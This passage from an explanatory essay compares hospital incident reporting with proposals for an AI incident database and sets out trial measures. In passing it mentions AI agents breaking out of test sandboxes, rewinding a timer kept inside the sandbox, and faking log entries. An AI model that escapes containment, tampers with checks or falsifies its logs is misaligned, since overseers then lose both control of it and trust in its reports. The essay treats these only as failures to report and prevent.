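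The later figure includes every kind of surveillance, not just incident reports. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. The large apparent improvement since 2012 may mean that hospitals became better at finding harm, without their employees reporting much more of it.

Legal requirements did not ensure reporting either. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, but hospitals reported only five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

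Few of the captured events led to improvements. The investigators had enough information to follow up 48 of them. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made changes after 11. If the other captured events were similar, the calculation is:

- 35% captured × 23% followed by changes = about 8% of harmful events

The result would be about 12% if hospitals had captured every event that the investigators could not classify. The inspector general made four recommendations to federal agencies, including one to agree on definitions of harm. Its tracker lists all four as unimplemented.

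### What hospitals changed

Some hospital reports led to useful fixes. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies, 35 of which looked at the effects of reporting. In 33 of these, hospitals or regulators had corrected something, such as a procedure or a label.

One example comes from the radiation oncology department at Johns Hopkins, a US hospital, where patients could receive parts of their treatment out of sequence. The department changed its system to hide treatment fields (the settings for each radiation beam) not in use for that patient. Nobody reported an out-of-sequence treatment afterwards. An absence of reports is usually weak evidence, but more convincing here because the change made the mistake much harder to make.

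Other results are harder to interpret. At a British children's hospital, medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year after two people began checking each item before dispensing it. The difference of about four errors a year could be chance. A group of 36 US hospitals recorded a 26% fall in death rates, adjusted for how ill patients were, but it was running several other safety programmes at the same time.

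Reporting seems to work better for reactions to medicines. Between 1969 and 2002, reports to the US Food and Drug Administration helped identify many drug reactions, which led to new warnings on labels, and 75 products left the market over safety concerns. A single hospital may see a rare reaction only once and dismiss it as bad luck, but a regulator with reports from the whole country can notice the pattern and act on it. Pooling reports of rare failures in AI training could help in the same way, if somebody had the authority to act on them.

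Overall, Stavropoulou and colleagues found little evidence that reporting improved outcomes for patients or that the corrections lasted, partly because few studies measured either. They also found no study that examined whether reports had exposed deeper management problems, such as how a hospital allocates its resources. An AI laboratory would miss a problem of this kind if it removed an agent's unnecessary administrator password without asking why engineers were too rushed to check its permissions.

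### Too many reports and too little action

English hospitals filed 612,414 incident reports in six months of 2011 and 2012, about 1% of which involved severe harm or death. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that filling in the forms took the equivalent of 1,184 full-time health service employees. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a commentary on patient safety research, argues that hospitals collect too much data and do too little with it. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3% of processed reports included written recommendations for preventing a repeat.

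People also stop reporting when their reports seem to change nothing. Seferian and colleagues describe nurses who are unsure what to report, fear punishment and rarely hear back. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) reports that missing feedback was still a problem.

The commentary calls for better analysis. The same researchers drew lessons for primary care from more than 60,000 reports by systematically coding what happened, what contributed to it and what might prevent it. A large collection can therefore be useful, but researchers had to do the coding, and a busy safety office may not have the time. *Improving the Value of Patient Safety Reporting Systems*, by Pronovost, Morlock and colleagues, adds that hospitals must use reports to choose priorities and design fixes, then check whether the fixes reduced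 harm.

Hospitals could also ask for fewer reports. Stavropoulou and colleagues found that reporting systems were more likely to improve safety when they had clear definitions, as in blood transfusion, and worked best when clinical teams ran them as part of a wider safety programme.

### What the AI Incident Database has achieved

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database because companies were repeating one another's mistakes. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, a June 2026 look back on eight years of work, McGregor (2026) writes that the Guardian used the project's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". He also writes that the OECD based its reporting framework partly on the project's work, and that the framework led to work on formal standards.

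McGregor also writes that the project has enabled thousands of researchers, educators and engineers to build better and safer systems, but he doesn't name a product that a developer changed because of it or cite a study that measures the database's effect on developers' practice. The uses he documents show that the database has informed journalists and standards bodies, which is valuable, but they don't show that it has prevented repeated failures.

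Most records describe a failure without explaining how to avoid it, which is one obstacle to making systems safer. The AI Incident Database's roadmap states that the database "only presents the problems". It lists plans to add advice on prevention and to give more prominence to post-mortems, in which a company explains what failed and what it will change.

At least one AI incident report clearly changed what another developer did, though no database played a part. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its old evaluations.

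McGregor believes that the wider effort has reached an impasse. He had expected companies and governments to share their own incident data, but they mostly have not. He attributes companies' silence to fear of lawsuits, and cites a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Governments are used to collecting reports of software vulnerabilities, but he thinks that collecting evidence of harm is politically harder because it could increase the liability of powerful companies.

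He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, and governments to start with security incidents. The advice to companies might make their own products safer, but it would not help anyone else unless the companies shared the requirements. A company that had reversed a reward by mistake might share the rule "check the sign of the reward before every run" without admitting what happened. That would be better than sharing nothing, though engineers elsewhere may ignore a rule if they don't know what incident led to it. Starting with security incidents is politically sensible, but it would leave out the reversed reward.

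### How a research-stage database could fail

Developers might report only trivial events, or those that outsiders already know about. The best remedy is to copy the hospital studies and have an auditor search the logs of a sample of test runs for incidents, then check whether the developer reported them. This should be easier than in a hospital, because software can record nearly everything an agent does. The auditor would need a complete list of past runs to sample from, and should favour risky ones, such as those with internet access.

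Even honest reports could do damage if people used the totals to rank companies. Pham, Girard and Pronovost (2013), in *What to do With Healthcare Incident Reporting Systems*, warn that hospital incident reports cannot measure safety. Suppose one AI developer has 50 incidents and reports 45, while another has 200 and reports 20. A ranking by reports would make the second developer look more than twice as safe, although it had four times as many incidents. An auditor could instead publish the share that each developer reported, which would be 90% for the first and 10% for the second. This would reward candour, but a developer that reports most of its incidents could still be dangerous.

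Reports could also pile up unread. If a database has five analysts who each work 220 days a year and need two days per report, they can handle 550 reports a year. The database's operators should set the reporting threshold with that limit in mind. They should also tell everyone who files a report what came of it. AI could do some of the sorting, though people would still have to check the serious cases.

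Some lessons from incidents will stop applying as models change. A hospital may use the same drug for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months. Engineers who read that one model's faked log entries are easy to spot could become too confident about its successor. However, many of the failures in 2026 had causes outside the model, including open internet connections and impossible tasks, and lessons about those causes should last much longer. A database's operators could turn lessons about a model's behaviour into tests to run on each new model. They would need to replace these tests occasionally, since a model might pass one only because the answer was in its training data.

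### What a trial could measure

A hospital trial in Los Angeles shows how researchers could test whether better reporting makes people safer. *Comparing the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Berdahl, Henreid and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan. (This SAFE is unrelated to the AI industry's draft of the same name.) The researchers randomly assigned 20 nursing units either to carry on as usual or to try a new approach, in which each unit chooses one kind of medication error to focus on. The nurses learn to write more informative reports about that error, and later hear what investigators found and what will change.

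The researchers also review the records of 1,520 hospital stays for errors that nobody reported. If reports double, this review lets them tell whether errors increased or nurses reported a larger share of them. The trial was still under way when Seferian and colleagues described their pilot work in 2025.

A trial of an AI database could use similar measures.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it could mislead |
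|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents that developers report | Auditors search a sample of logs | Auditors and developers may miss the same incidents |
| Number of contributing causes in each report | Analysts classify the causes | A longer list may be less accurate |
| Share of reports that lead to a change | The database follows up each report | A reminder email counts the same as a redesigned sandbox |
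| Share of other teams that apply a lesson | Auditors inspect their systems | Some teams would have fixed the problem anyway |
| Repeat incidents per million comparable runs | Auditors compare logs from before and after a lesson | New models or tasks may change the rate |

There are too few frontier laboratories to randomize by company, but researchers could randomize teams within them. Suppose 40 teams keep a timer inside the sandbox, where a model could rewind it. Twenty teams, chosen at random, receive the lesson immediately, and the other 20 receive it three months later. Just before the second group receives it, auditors find that 16 teams in the first group have moved the timer out of the sandbox, compared with nine in the second. If the lesson had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in twenty, so the result would be reasonable evidence that the lesson helped.

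Teams in the same company talk to one another, so those not sent a lesson could still hear about it, which could make the lesson look less effective than it was. Withholding an urgent warning from half the teams would also be wrong. For serious hazards, researchers could warn everyone immediately but send some teams a written bulletin and others a ready-made test, then compare how many teams in each group fixed the problem.

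Measuring the effect on actual break-ins would be much harder. Anthropic's July review found about one break-in per 23,500 runs. At that rate, a trial would need roughly a million runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a database had halved the rate. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that break-ins are independent, and four of the six in the review involved the same model and company. A trial lasting a few months could measure whether teams fix known faults, but finding out whether serious incidents become rarer would probably take years of data from several laboratories.
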